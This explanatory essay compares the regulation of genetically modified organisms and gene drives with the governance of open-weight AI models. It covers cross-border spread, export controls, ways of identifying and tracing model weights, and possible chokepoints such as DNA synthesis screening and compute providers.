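Consent for an experimental GMO release covers a named site, and even consent to market a GMO product applies only within the EU. These limits work for a potato but not for an organism that spreads as readily as a gene drive mosquito. *Recent advances in threshold-dependent gene drives for mosquitoes* warns that drives that copy themselves will inevitably cross political borders. One government's consent could in effect decide for a continent. Think Global Health lists the mosquitoes' possible spread to countries that never agreed as a legitimate concern. The Cartagena Protocol deals with organisms that cross borders, and in October 2026 the UN's biodiversity conference adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to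 accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Still, Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, found no integrated global framework for the risks of bioengineering, only a patchwork of overlapping treaties and bodies.

People in any country can download open weights on the day they are released. A developer could block downloads from some countries, but users there can route the request through another country or wait for someone to repost the file. Modified mosquitoes take years to spread across a continent, which gives neighbouring countries time to object.

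In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that controlled the export of certain closed weights but excluded published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticises that exclusion. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The exclusion exempted the models over which there is least control, as did a later US exemption of open models from pre-release testing. But requiring an export licence for a file that anyone can download would not have stopped people abroad from getting it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

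### Finding a gene and recognising a model

An inspector who knows the DNA sequence of a modified crop can identify it by testing a single leaf, because every cell carries the inserted gene. The test misses modifications the inspector hasn't been told about, which is how unapproved rice stayed in American seed for years.

Recognising an unaltered model is even easier. A short calculation turns the file into a fingerprint, and identical files always give the same one. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. An investigator can try to trace an altered copy by comparing its weights with the original's, since light retraining usually moves them only a little. This comparison fails for a distilled model because it shares no weights with its source.

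Often the investigator can examine only the model's answers. Developers can train a model to give a distinctive reply to a secret question or to leave a statistical pattern in its text, but Tse and colleagues note that such signals are harder to sustain in open models than in models served through an API. Sometimes a model can be identified because its answers resemble those of a known model. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called "miqu", and people noticed that it answered much like a closed model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an early version.

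The larger difference is that outsiders can sample plants growing in the open but can't examine a model on a private server. Anyone can pick a leaf at the roadside and test it, which is how botanists found genetically modified oilseed rape beside railway lines.

### Physical things to control

Vermeer finds that genetic engineering involves physical assets that can be controlled. The work nearly always involves something physical, such as cell cultures or patients, and strict laws already cover it. Encryption lacks such assets because it is mostly knowledge and software. The United States treated encryption as a munition for years and restricted its export, but motivated users still obtained strong products. American companies also lost sales because of the policy, and the weak "export-grade" encryption it left in technical standards caused security problems long afterwards. Vermeer therefore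 advises policymakers to be wary of plans that rely heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

This objection to copying GMO law is serious, but it applies mainly after a model's weights are published. Until then, the developer keeps them on known machines, behind barriers that an inspector can check. Physical organisms can also escape control once they are outdoors, as genetically modified bentgrass did in Oregon. Organisms and weights differ most in the laboratory, where an authority can seize a strain and be fairly sure it has all of it.

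Genetic engineering is also becoming more like software. In 2002 scientists reported building a poliovirus from scratch, and a genetic sequence is as easy to email as any other text. Governments and industry responded by monitoring the step where a sequence is made into DNA. The National Academies describe voluntary screening by DNA manufacturers and 2010 US guidance that recommends checking customers and comparing their orders with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

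For AI, the corresponding step is running the model, and the companies to watch are those that rent out large numbers of chips. They could verify their customers' identities and cut off a model known to be stolen or dangerous. But Vermeer notes that if dangerous models can run on ordinary computers, there may be no physical asset left to control.
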